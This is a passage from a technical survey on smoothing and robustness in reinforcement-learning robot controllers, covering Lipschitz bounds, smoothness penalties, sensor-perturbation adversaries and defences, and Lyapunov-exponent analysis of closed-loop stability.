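over recorded states and actions, where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. If there is one action, with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ, the gradient is (a − μ)∇μ/σ², and the penalty averages ‖∇μ‖²/σ². Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the mean action less steep or by making the actions more random, and only the first of these smooths a robot that uses the mean action. Shin and colleagues rule out the second by fixing σ at 0.2. Like CAPS, a gradient penalty produces a tendency, because it is an average over states that training happened to visit.

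*Spectral normalization* guarantees a bound on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. Before using a weight matrix, the program divides it by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Neither the normalized layers nor the ReLU and tanh activations can then enlarge a difference between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, in the Euclidean norm, is at most 1. Shin and colleagues multiply the last layer by a coefficient λ, which makes the bound λ. The bound applies to every possible observation, including those far from the training data. However, their program only estimates the singular values, so a certifier should calculate them precisely for the finished network.

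Like any bound from the product of layer norms, this one can be stricter than necessary. For the throttle network, the product in the Euclidean norm is twice the true constant of 14.1, so a designer who set λ to 14.1 would reduce the steepest slope to 7.1.

In simulation, the two methods worked about equally well for TOCABI. The average change in torque from one step to the next was 27.4 without smoothing, 9.8 with a gradient penalty and 9.3 with spectral normalization at λ = 0.2. The average tracking errors were 0.0037, 0.0042 and 0.0039, respectively, and the differences between them were tiny compared with the spread of the errors. Spectral normalization needed 12 gigabytes of graphics memory during training, compared with 19 for the gradient penalty.

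On the real robot, both methods removed the visible vibration. But in the three five-second tests, tracking errors were 1.5 to 2.5 times as large with spectral normalization as with the gradient penalty. The results were also sensitive to λ. Torques were still jerky at 0.5, and the actor failed to learn at all at 0.1.

Other designs offer a guarantee with less waste. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) constructs the weights so that the network always satisfies a chosen bound. This bound is as tight as the best one semidefinite programming can prove for an ordinary network, and training can adjust the underlying parameters without constraints. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses networks with an exact Lipschitz constant of 1 and multiplies their output by a constant the designer chooses. Even a perfectly tight bound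 reduces reward if the designer sets it below the steepness the task requires.

### Adaptive constants

A single Lipschitz bound has to suit every state. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) attribute fluctuating actions to the high Lipschitz constants of actor networks and propose a network that adjusts its constant during training. Their method is a form of gradient normalization, which in its simplest version divides the network's output by the size of its Jacobian at the current observation and multiplies the result by a constant K. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the slope is then K or very slightly less. But the Jacobian changes suddenly at the boundary between two regions, and the rescaled output can too. The technique therefore controls the local slope but doesn't by itself guarantee a bound across boundaries. When training adjusts K, the designer also doesn't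 choose the limit.

The successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), treats noisy observations and a steep policy as separate causes of fluctuating actions. One layer splits the recent observations into frequencies and learns which to suppress. The next layers compute the action and are trained with a penalty on the size of their Jacobian. This penalty lowers the Lipschitz constant but doesn't bound it. The study reports smoother actions and better resistance to noise than earlier methods, in simulation and on real machines.

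Kwak and Hwang provide an outside measurement of what the original LipsNet costs. They trained actors with SAC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Walker, which has two legs. Their smoothness scores use the same formula as before but are on a different scale. The last two rows include their own method, action smoothing by aligning actions with predictions from preceding states (ASAP):

| Actor | Hopper return | Hopper score | Walker return | Walker score |
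|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 3,349 | 0.856 | 4,476 | 0.823 |
| CAPS | 3,413 | 0.793 | 4,320 | 0.815 |
| LipsNet | 2,798 | 0.838 | 3,942 | 0.915 |
| ASAP | 3,448 | 0.498 | 4,665 | 0.578 |
| LipsNet with ASAP | 3,105 | 0.381 | 4,475 | 0.485 |

LipsNet lost 16 per cent of the return on Hopper and 12 per cent on Walker without making the actions noticeably smoother. This single comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so it may understate how well LipsNet can perform with careful tuning. Kwak and Hwang also note that changes to the network's structure can require extra computation every time the robot acts, whereas penalties such as CAPS add computation only during training.

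### Predicting the action from the preceding state

Kwak and Hwang object that CAPS creates neighbouring states by adding random noise, which may produce states the machine could never be in. They instead define two states as similar if both could follow from the same preceding state. To apply this definition, they give the actor a second output that predicts the action at step t from the state at step t − 1. One penalty trains the prediction to match the action, and another pulls the action towards the prediction. If small random differences in the next state lead to very different actions, no single prediction can match them all, so the actor has to change its action less sharply as the state changes.

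Another penalty, taken from earlier research, depends on the second difference of the actions, a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}. For the steadily rising actions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, this difference is zero, whereas the temporal penalty in CAPS would penalize both steps. For the oscillating actions 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is −0.8.

ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43 per cent with PPO and 28 per cent with SAC, and the return stayed similar or improved in most tasks. In a more realistic simulator, a robot arm reaching for a target moved more smoothly and accurately, and its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. On simulated rough terrain, ANYmal's score fell from 3.50 to 2.86 and its return from 16.7 to 16.1, a loss well within the variation between runs. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average return hardly changed but the spread of returns doubled, which Kwak and Hwang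 attribute to training runs that explored too little.

The method's proof limits how far apart two similar states can be, but it doesn't limit how much the action can differ between them. The penalties encourage smoothness without guaranteeing it, and their strength depends on randomness in training. If each state had only one possible successor, a good enough predictor could match a very steep actor exactly, and the penalty would disappear.

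### Limits in physical units

A penalty weight of 0.5 has no obvious physical meaning for a robot, so two recent methods let the designer specify physical limits instead. He and Nakamura start from the greatest stiffness a humanoid should have in each direction and calculate the corresponding limit on the actor's Jacobian. Training then penalises only the amount by which the actor exceeds that limit. In simulated walking, this cut the jitter in the actions by about a quarter and energy use by about a third compared with an actor without smoothing, while the rewards for following commands stayed very similar. The jitter in the joint velocities increased slightly. On a real robot, after a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked a hand downwards, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4.

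He and Nakamura describe their stiffness limit as soft. In one simulation, they set the maximum stiffness of a hand to 200 newtons per metre and pushed down on it with a constant force, and the hand moved as if its stiffness were about 400. In a stepping test, however, the measured joint stiffness stayed within its limit in the directions they sampled.

Panchal and colleagues set limits on speed, acceleration, torque and the rate at which actions change. The limits are much higher for the legs than for the arms, because the legs have to absorb shocks from the ground while the arms may be carrying something. When a joint comes within 30 per cent of a limit, the training run may end at that step, which forfeits all later rewards. The probability of ending the run rises as the joint gets closer to the limit. Beyond the limit it is at least 50 per cent per step for the arms and 25 per cent for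 the legs, so breaking the limit is rarely worthwhile.

In simulation, the method reduced the rate of change of the upper body's actions to 0.65, compared with 1.72 for smoothness rewards and 1.76 for a gradient penalty. For the legs, the rate was 5.92 with smoothness rewards and 8.75 with the gradient penalty. These results don't guarantee smooth actions after training, because nothing then stops the actor from exceeding a limit. The method also limits how the robot moves in the situations it trained on, which is different from limiting its response to a wrong observation.

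### When smoothness costs reward

Smoothing loses little reward, and can even raise it, when the abruptness was an accident of training. In the simple tracking task the smooth rule is best, and the robot arm that became more accurate with ASAP may be a similar case. The loss is larger when the task needs quick changes of action. With PPO on Hopper, CAPS cut the smoothness score (lower is smoother) from 1.71 to 0.28, but the return fell from 2,902 to 2,362. ASAP smoothed the actions even more and reached a return of 2,691. Kwak and Hwang think the remaining loss comes from too much smoothing where the robot has to react fast.

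A controller smoothed beyond a certain point stops working, as in the unstable one-number system. In their comparison, He and Nakamura used a limit of 2.0 for the gradient penalty because a lower limit made the humanoid unstable.

A controller that earns a lower reward in simulation can still work better on the real machine, because the simulated reward usually leaves out overheated motors, worn gears and vibration that the simulator can't reproduce. TOCABI's unsmoothed actor had a lower tracking error in simulation than either of the smoothed actors, but it could not walk. Low current draw isn't enough to judge a controller by either, since a drone that draws little current but responds sluggishly may hit something.

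Li and van Kampen's algorithm adjusts the penalty weight during flight instead of keeping it fixed. It derives a limit on changes of action from how fast the aircraft's control surfaces can move, then raises the weight when the changes exceed this limit and lowers it when they don't. In simulation, the aircraft flew more smoothly and followed its commands more accurately than with the same learning method without the penalty. Because the weight responds only after a violation, the algorithm doesn't guarantee that changes stay within the limit.

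## Worst-case errors in the observation

Smoothing an actor limits how much its action changes when the observation is slightly wrong. The reward lost because of a wrong observation has to be analyzed separately, because one bad action affects every later state. Most research on this loss starts from the state-adversarial decision process, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020.

### False observations with real consequences

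An ordinary decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations that the actor might receive in state s, and a function ν, the *adversary*, that picks one of them. The actor receives ν(s), but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state s. On simulated robots, B(s) usually contains every observation within the perturbation budget ε. The adversary can represent a person who tampers with the signals or the worst sensor errors that the budget allows.

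For a fixed policy, there is always a worst adversary that gives it the lowest possible return from every state. Finding a best policy is harder, as a small example from Zhang and colleagues shows. There are three states, and the actor can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a return of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

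| Policy | True observations | Worst case from state 1 | Worst case from state 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 from every state | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 from state 1, otherwise 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 from every state | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is best when observations are true, but it earns nothing if state 1 looks like state 2 and the other two look like state 1. The other policies ignore the observation, so false observations don't affect them. The coin toss is better from state 1, and staying is better from states 2 and 3. No policy can match both, because guaranteeing 100 from states 2 and 3 requires staying whatever the observation, which earns nothing from state 1. An optimal policy is normally one that is best from every state, so none exists in this example.

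This adversary is extremely powerful. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, consider only errors that can't change which action is best. Under this restriction, the policy that is optimal without errors is also optimal with them. They argue that the assumption holds in most practical tasks, but it is strong for continuous control. In the simple tracking task, where the best action equals the tracking error, any error in the observation changes the best action, so the assumption permits no observation errors at all.

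### A limit on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a given policy can lose. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s with true observations, and let V_ν(s) be the return under the worst adversary. Then for every state

V(s) − V_ν(s) ≤ αD,

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max.

Here R_max is again the size of the largest reward. D measures how much a permitted error can change the actor's distribution of actions. It is the largest *total variation distance* between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and observations ŝ in B(s). This distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

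The proof treats the actor and the adversary together as a second policy, then applies an older result about how far the returns of two policies can differ. Roughly, the two policies choose different actions with probability at most D at each step. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter, and each different choice can affect the reward of about 100 later steps, so the constant is in the tens of thousands.

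Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct α to 2R_max/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this raises it from 19,802 R_max to 20,000 R_max, which makes little practical difference. If rewards are never negative, a policy can't lose more than 100 R_max anyway, so the limit is informative only when D is below 0.005. For an actor with Gaussian noise, that means the mean action can move by only about a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. Andam and colleagues also tighten the limit by replacing the largest distance with an average over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. The theorem is still more useful for justifying a penalty on changes of action than for certifying a robot.

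### How researchers look for the worst error

Besides trying random errors, a program can search for a harmful one by gradient, as described earlier, but it needs a score to worsen.

One way to score an error is by how much it changes the action, but a large change is not always harmful. When the throttle is half open, errors of 0.05 metres per second in the two speeds can make the controller close it or open it fully. Both change the action by 0.5, but if another car has stopped just ahead, only opening the throttle is dangerous.

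A more direct score is the estimated return. The search is then for a false observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q(s, a) in the true state s. The critic from training is often unsuitable for this because it may be inaccurate, and PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, not of an action. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new critic on runs of the finished actor and penalised it for sharp changes in its estimate after small changes in action. They call this search *robust Sarsa* and also combined it with the search for the largest change in action.

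They reported these average returns in 2020 for ordinary PPO actors:

| Task | ε | Undisturbed | Random errors | Largest change in action | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 884 |

The Humanoid's return was slightly higher with random errors than without, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The strongest search cut its return by 83 per cent, to 884. The Humanoid earns about 5 points for each step it stays upright, so this return suggests that it usually fell within about 180 steps, or less than three seconds. The size of a change in action can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. On Walker, the search for the largest change in action hardly reduced the actor's return, while the strongest search cut it by 80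 per cent.

### Why random errors do so little

Much of this gap arises because worst-case errors add up while random errors mostly cancel. Suppose an action is a weighted sum of n inputs, every weight has size c, and each input may be wrong by up to ε. The worst errors all push the action the same way and change it by ncε. Independent random errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε, typically change it by only √(n/3) · cε. The worst case is therefore √(3n) times as large as the typical one, which is about 6 times for Hopper's 11 inputs and 34 times for the Humanoid's 376. Real actors are not linear and their weights differ, so these ratios only illustrate the mechanism. The Humanoid's ratio also overstates the danger to a real robot, whose sensors would not measure most of those inputs.

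Timing further increases the difference between the effects of adversarial and random errors. Random errors change direction from step to step, and a heavy body averages them out. An adversary can keep the errors in the same direction for many steps or time them to the machine's natural rhythm, as in the pole-balancing experiment of Wang and colleagues. Longer random tests wouldn't find such a sequence, because with 11 inputs the chance that every random error has the worst sign is 1 in 2,048 for a single step and about 1 in 10³³ for ten steps in a row.

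A good result with random errors is evidence only about that kind of noise. A badly calibrated sensor can be wrong by the same amount all day and stay within the same error limit, but a test with independent noise never reproduces that constant error.

### Penalising the worst nearby change

The theorem suggests keeping D small during training. For a PPO actor with mean action μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ, Zhang and colleagues add the penalty

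½ Σ max ‖(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ‖²,

where the sum is over recorded states and each maximum is over the observations ŝ in B(s). In the earlier example of a car that is 0.15 metres per second too slow, very small random errors leave the throttle fully open and add nothing to the CAPS penalty. The worst error within ε = 0.05 closes the throttle halfway, and with σ = 0.5 this adds ½ × (0.5/0.5)² = 0.5 to the new penalty. The training program finds each maximum by the noisy gradient search or the relaxation described earlier.

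With the gradient search, the regularized Humanoid controller had a return of 6,624 undisturbed and 6,074 under the strongest attack. Its undisturbed return was a quarter higher than the ordinary actor's, which fits the earlier evidence that abruptness is often an accidental result of training. The improvement was smaller for Hopper, whose return still fell from 3,523 to 1,403 under attack, and for Walker, whose return fell from 4,912 to 2,468.

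Plain adversarial training did much worse. This method, borrowed from image classification, feeds the actor false observations during training and otherwise leaves the algorithm unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues did this for half of the training steps, the Humanoid earned only 234 even without an attack, and Hopper earned 174. Part of the problem was the attack used in training. Because PPO has no estimate of Q, the program chose the observation ŝ with the lowest estimated value V(ŝ), which resembles a bad situation but need not lead to a bad action. Another likely reason is that a robot that keeps falling gets little experience of walking, whereas a classifier can still learn from a noisy image because the image keeps its correct label.

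### Adversaries that learn

The 2020 searches chose the error at each step separately. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a second network, the adversary, to choose the errors. The adversary receives the true state and outputs a false observation, and its reward is the negative of the actor's reward. Once the actor's weights are fixed, the actor can be treated as part of the environment, so finding the worst adversary becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. PPO can train the adversary without access to the actor's weights. Because training maximises the long-run total reward, the adversary can choose an error that does little immediate harm but leads to a fall later.

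With ε = 0.15, an ordinary PPO actor for the four-legged Ant earned 5,687 undisturbed, 5,261 with random errors and 268 under robust Sarsa. Under the learned adversary it earned −872, because the robot moved in the opposite direction. The 2020 regularizer was weaker than it had seemed, but it still helped. Regularized Walker earned 3,808 under robust Sarsa and 2,908 under the learned adversary, and regularized Hopper, which earned 3,705 undisturbed, fell to 1,076. Plain adversarial training did better than in 2020 in that it produced a working Hopper actor, which earned 2,755 undisturbed, but that actor earned only 291 under attack.

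*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 2020 defence fell to stronger attacks because the study had no practical adversary that took long-term reward into account. The paper illustrates the point with two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow and the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A smoother actor could still take the narrow bridge in fog, so robustness here means choosing the wide one.

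The 2021 study demonstrates the same point without a neural network. A table stores the best action for each cell of a small grid, and the adversary may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent normally reaches its goal, but under attack it repeatedly walks into a trap. Anyone can read this policy, and its weakness does not come from a steep network. A policy with memory almost eliminated the problem, because earlier observations and actions carry information about the agent's true position.

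For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the actor and the adversary in turns, each against the latest version of the other. They tried this with and without memory and the 2020 regularizer. These are the results for Ant, where the last column is the lowest return under six kinds of attack:

| Actor | Undisturbed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with regularizer | 4,292 | 2,511 |
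| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| Alternating training | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating training with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Alternating training with memory and regularizer | 5,359 | 3,765 |

On Ant, memory and alternating training helped little without the regularizer. Combining all three lowered the undisturbed return by only 6 per cent relative to the ordinary actor and gave the best worst-case result in all four tasks tested.

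### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Alternating training needs roughly twice as much experience, because the adversary must also be trained. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by deriving the adversary from the actor's critic. The adversary's reward is the negative of the actor's, so its expected return is too, and the adversary needs no separate learning process. This also makes the approach compatible with algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC.

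Training for robustness can also greatly reduce ordinary performance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary Ant actor had a return of 5,381 undisturbed, 5,329 with random errors and −3,107 in the worst case. An actor trained against the strongest adversary had a return of 1,709 undisturbed and 1,648 in the worst case. Across four tasks, such training lowered the undisturbed return by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues think the strongest adversary creates many mediocre solutions that no small change of weights can improve, so training gets stuck in one. They therefore adjust the adversary's strength during training, and report that this consistently improves on the plain method.

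The Ant figures also show why the percentage of return lost is a poor measure of robustness. The robust actor lost only 4 per cent, but a robot that stood still regardless of what it observed would lose nothing.

Testing has also become much harsher. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested six defences against 432 configurations of one type of learned adversary. Most of the strongest 5 per cent against one defence were not among the strongest against another. Earlier studies typically used 30 to about 200 adversaries, so some defences may have looked robust only because nobody had tuned an attack for them. The paper also reports that the code for the 2020 regularizer implemented the noisy gradient search incorrectly, and that later codebases inherited the error.

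In their two 2026 papers, Andam and colleagues tested each actor against 2,328 learned adversaries, with these results:

| Task | 2020 regularizer, undisturbed | 2020 regularizer, worst | Best new method, undisturbed | Best new method, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The best new results on HalfCheetah and Walker come from treating robustness as a constraint. The designer sets the largest acceptable loss, such as 20 per cent of the return. Training raises the weight of the penalty while the estimated loss is above this limit and lowers it otherwise. The best result on Hopper comes from a method that reuses ordinary training runs. It calculates how far a worst-case error could change the probability of each recorded action and reweights the run accordingly. For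 example, if an error could make each of three good actions 10 per cent less likely, the run counts 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 times as much.

These are large improvements, but the constraint does not guarantee that losses stay within the chosen limit. On Hopper, an actor trained with a tolerance of 20 per cent lost 43 per cent of its return. The training program drops some terms of the theoretical bound and estimates others from recorded runs, so it can accept a policy that breaks the limit. The scores are also interquartile means, which make comparisons between methods more stable by leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs, but a safety engineer would care most about the worst quarter.

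The older regularizer's collapse on Walker seems to depend on a small number of adversaries. The reweighting method did better on average than the regularizer against the worst 2 per cent of adversaries or any smaller share, but the regularizer did better when the average included more of them.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods across 273 kinds of disturbance, including wrong observations, altered physics and delays. The 2021 combination of alternating training, memory and the regularizer did best under observation errors, although the comparison did not include the newest methods. Domain randomization did best under altered physics and delayed actions, so an actor that copes with wrong observations may still fail when its commands arrive late. The average advantage of robust methods over ordinary ones shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to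 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference return. When several disturbances occurred together, even the strongest methods fell below half of their undisturbed score.

### Sensors are not adversaries

One objection to all these tests is that sensors will almost never produce the errors an adversary would choose. The probabilities above support this for independent random noise. The usual reply is that nobody knows the distribution of the real errors, which may include constant offsets, slow drift and faults that affect several sensors at once. A guarantee that an actor will earn at least 4,000 under every error within the budget holds for any distribution of errors within that budget. Some errors may also be deliberate, and Zhang and colleagues mention attackers who intercept the signals between a sensor and the controller.

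This reply is sound for a proven worst case, but all the attack figures above come from searches. A search that finds no failure proves little, because a stronger adversary may find one. The 2020 regularizer kept a return of 2,468 on Walker in the original tests but only 401 in the 2026 tests, although the later tests used a newly trained actor and a newer simulator.

A search that finds a failure proves that some sequence of permitted errors makes the simulated actor fail. It doesn't show that a real sensor would ever produce that sequence. The budget limits each input separately, so it allows physically implausible combinations, such as a joint whose reported position rises while its reported velocity is negative.

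Neither side of this argument establishes how often natural errors come close to the harmful ones. Andam and colleagues write that judging an actor only by its worst result can be "overly conservative" in less critical applications, so they average the return over a chosen share of the strongest adversaries. Because this is a share of attacks rather than of days in operation, the average does not estimate how often a robot would fail. The ANYmal experiments, discussed below, bring the question closer to real hardware.

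A proof would avoid the uncertainty of searching, and Zhang and colleagues obtained one for the video game Pong, where their network chooses from a short list of moves. They used relaxation to prove that no error of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel could change any move during the test games, so every game and its score would stay the same. A robot's torques, however, vary continuously, so even a tiny error usually changes them slightly, which also changes the next state. Limits on each action then do not give a limit on the return unless the proof includes the robot's equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most tasks because of this complexity. Research on such guarantees continues, for example in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

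## How a small difference grows in the closed loop

When a robot receives one wrong observation and only correct ones afterwards, its path may return to the one it would otherwise have taken, run alongside it, or move steadily away from it. Which of these happens depends on more than the steepness of the actor.

The unstable one-number system used earlier shows why. With the strength of the motor absorbed into the controller's coefficient, it becomes

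s′ = 1.2s − ks,

where s is the deviation, s′ is the deviation one step later and k is the steepness of the controller. Two copies that start a distance d apart are (1.2 − k)d apart after one step. The difference therefore dies out only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2.

| Steepness k | Multiplier per step | Size of a 0.01 difference after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.00005 |
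| 2.3 | −1.1 | 1.17 |

With k = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 in the state changes the action by only 0.001, yet the two copies end up more than 1 apart. The controller with k = 1.2 is twelve times as steep but removes the difference in one step.

In a larger system, a small difference d between two states changes in one step to approximately

d′ = (F + GJ)d.

Here F describes how the next state depends on the current one with the action held fixed, G describes how the next state depends on the action, and J is the actor's Jacobian. In the one-number system, F is 1.2, G is −1 and J is k. Smoothness penalties act only on J, but growth depends on the whole bracket and on how the brackets at successive states multiply.

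### Lyapunov exponents

The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate:

λ₁ = limit of (1/t) ln(|d_t| / |d_0|),

where d_0 is a vanishingly small initial difference, d_t is the difference after t steps, and t grows without limit. In the one-number system, it is ln|1.2 − k|, which is 0.095 for k = 0.1 and −0.105 for k = 2.1. A positive exponent means that small differences grow, and a negative one means that they shrink. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the exponent doesn't depend on the units of the state. A change of units alters the ratio by at most a fixed factor, which stops mattering when divided by a large t.

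A system with N state dimensions has N exponents. A tiny ball of starting states stretches into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of its axes. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of its volume. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify systems by the signs of these two numbers:

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Classification |
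|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | stable |
| positive | negative | chaotic |
| positive | positive | unstable |

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. A positive Lyapunov exponent and a negative sum of exponents don't establish this, because a negative sum means only that volumes shrink, and trajectories can still be unbounded. If one direction grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and another shrinks by half, the sum is about −0.6, but almost every trajectory grows without bound. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) also warn in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that an unstable equilibrium gives a positive exponent without any chaos. For example, a small tilt in an upright 30-centimetre pendulum grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.17 seconds until the pendulum falls.

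One of their examples shows how little a controller needs to produce chaos. The next state is s′ = (1 − s)a, and the controller sets a = θs. With θ = 4, this gives

s′ = 4s(1 − s).

If s starts between 0 and 1, it stays there, but the difference between two nearby trajectories doubles at each step on average. An initial difference of 0.0001 becomes large after about 13 steps. This controller is a single multiplication with a slope of 4, so chaos can occur even when the actor is neither opaque nor especially steep. The system's only exponent is positive, which makes the sum of exponents positive, so the table would wrongly classify the system as unstable.

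### Chaos in trained controllers

Young and Pugeault measured exponents for seven simulated tasks. In the three simplest, the actor had to move a point to a target, balance a pole on a cart, or swing the pole up and then balance it. In the other four, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to run. For each task, they trained three actors with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the system and trains the actor on the model's predictions.

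After training, they moved the simulated body itself by 0.0001 in each state dimension and ran the closed loop for 1,000 steps. Such a difference can't keep growing exponentially, because the legs have a limited range of motion. The program therefore recorded the growth every ten steps and scaled the difference back to its original size. If the difference grew from 0.0001 to 0.0004 in ten steps, for example, the growth rate for those steps would be ln(4)/10 ≈ 0.14 per step, which would go into the average. The program also kept the differences in the various dimensions at right angles to each other, since otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth.

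On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents. On the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so a small disturbance died out. Dreamer V3's exponents on the same tasks were slightly positive, between 0.015 and 0.033 per step. All of the algorithms earned far more reward than a controller that did nothing, so the reward did not show whether a small disturbance would grow or die out.

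The study has only three actors per combination, but its results on the four harder tasks were consistent across three quite different algorithms, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training method. The physical effect can be fast. When Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, its rewards under a SAC actor clearly diverged after about 50 steps.

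With no actions, the exponent was zero on every task. Young and Pugeault correctly conclude that the learned controllers directly influence the stability of the system. However, this result does not show that the networks made stable walking machines unstable. A walker without torques collapses, and a body lying on the floor amplifies small differences very little, so the zero mostly reflects the collapse.

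A fairer comparison separates the difficulty of the posture from the effect of feedback. The *open-loop* exponent measures how differences grow if both copies receive the same fixed sequence of actions. In the one-number system, it is ln(1.2) ≈ 0.18 for every k. The *closed-loop* exponent, which Young and Pugeault measured, includes the controller's corrections. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) describes it as measuring the instability that the policy fails to suppress.

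Standing upright has a large open-loop exponent. Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, used this to train actors without a task reward. They trained the actors with PPO, rewarding them for reaching states where the sum of the positive open-loop exponents was large, and the actors raised double and triple pendulums from hanging to almost upright. With an added reward for forward speed, simulated robots learned to run and hop upright. With the speed reward alone, they bounced and scooted along the ground. Useful postures can therefore be very unstable without a controller, and the stability of the closed loop depends on how much of that instability the controller removes.

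### Jagged returns

Small differences in the state can also change the return. If they grow by a factor of e^λ₁ per step, their discounted effect grows when λ₁ > −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.01 per step.

Suppose a physical stop keeps s between −1 and 1 in the one-number system with k = 0.1, and each step has a cost of |s|. If s starts at exactly 0, the total cost is zero. If s starts at 0.0001, the system reaches the stop after 97 steps, and the total discounted cost is about 42. If s starts at 0.00000001, the system reaches the stop after 194 steps, and the cost is still about 16. Making the initial error 10,000 times smaller reduces the cost by only 62 per cent.

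Wang, Herbert and Gao prove a general version. Above the threshold, the limit on how much the return can change after an initial difference δ is no longer proportional to δ but to δ^α, where

α = −ln γ / λ₁.

For Dreamer V3's walking actors, λ₁ averaged 0.161, so α is about 0.06, and dividing the initial error by 10,000 lowers this limit by only 44 per cent. In a chaotic system, the same thing can happen around every starting state, not just around one equilibrium. The graph of the return can become a *fractal*, jagged at every scale and with no slope at any point.

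The theorem only limits how rough the return can be, so the return may be smoother. For example, if every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however chaotic the motion is. Over a finite number of steps with smooth physics, the return also has a slope, although the slope may be enormous. But when Young and Pugeault gradually increased the size of one initial disturbance to a SAC walker, its total reward rose and fell sharply, even though the actor did well on average.

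The same limit applies to small changes in the network's weights, which may make training harder. Wang, Herbert and Gao moved the weights of an untrained Hopper actor along a line. The total cost changed almost linearly for γ = 0.8 but was jagged for γ = 0.99, a very common setting.

### Penalising divergence

Young and Pugeault's remedy uses the model that Dreamer V3 has already learned. The model is random, so starting it several times from the same state gives several plausible futures. The training program generates three of them and adds the penalty

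Σ [Var(S_t) + Var(H_t)]

to the actor's objective, where S_t are the predicted states at step t, H_t are the model's internal memories, and Var is the variance across the three futures. The actor then does better if it chooses actions after which the futures stay together. These are the average results:

| Task | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty |
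|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Balance pole | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Swing up pole | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

Only the simplest task changed from divergence to convergence, and the exponent for swinging up a pole increased. At these rates, an error of 0.0001 in the walking task grows to 1 after about 66 steps instead of 57, which makes little practical difference.

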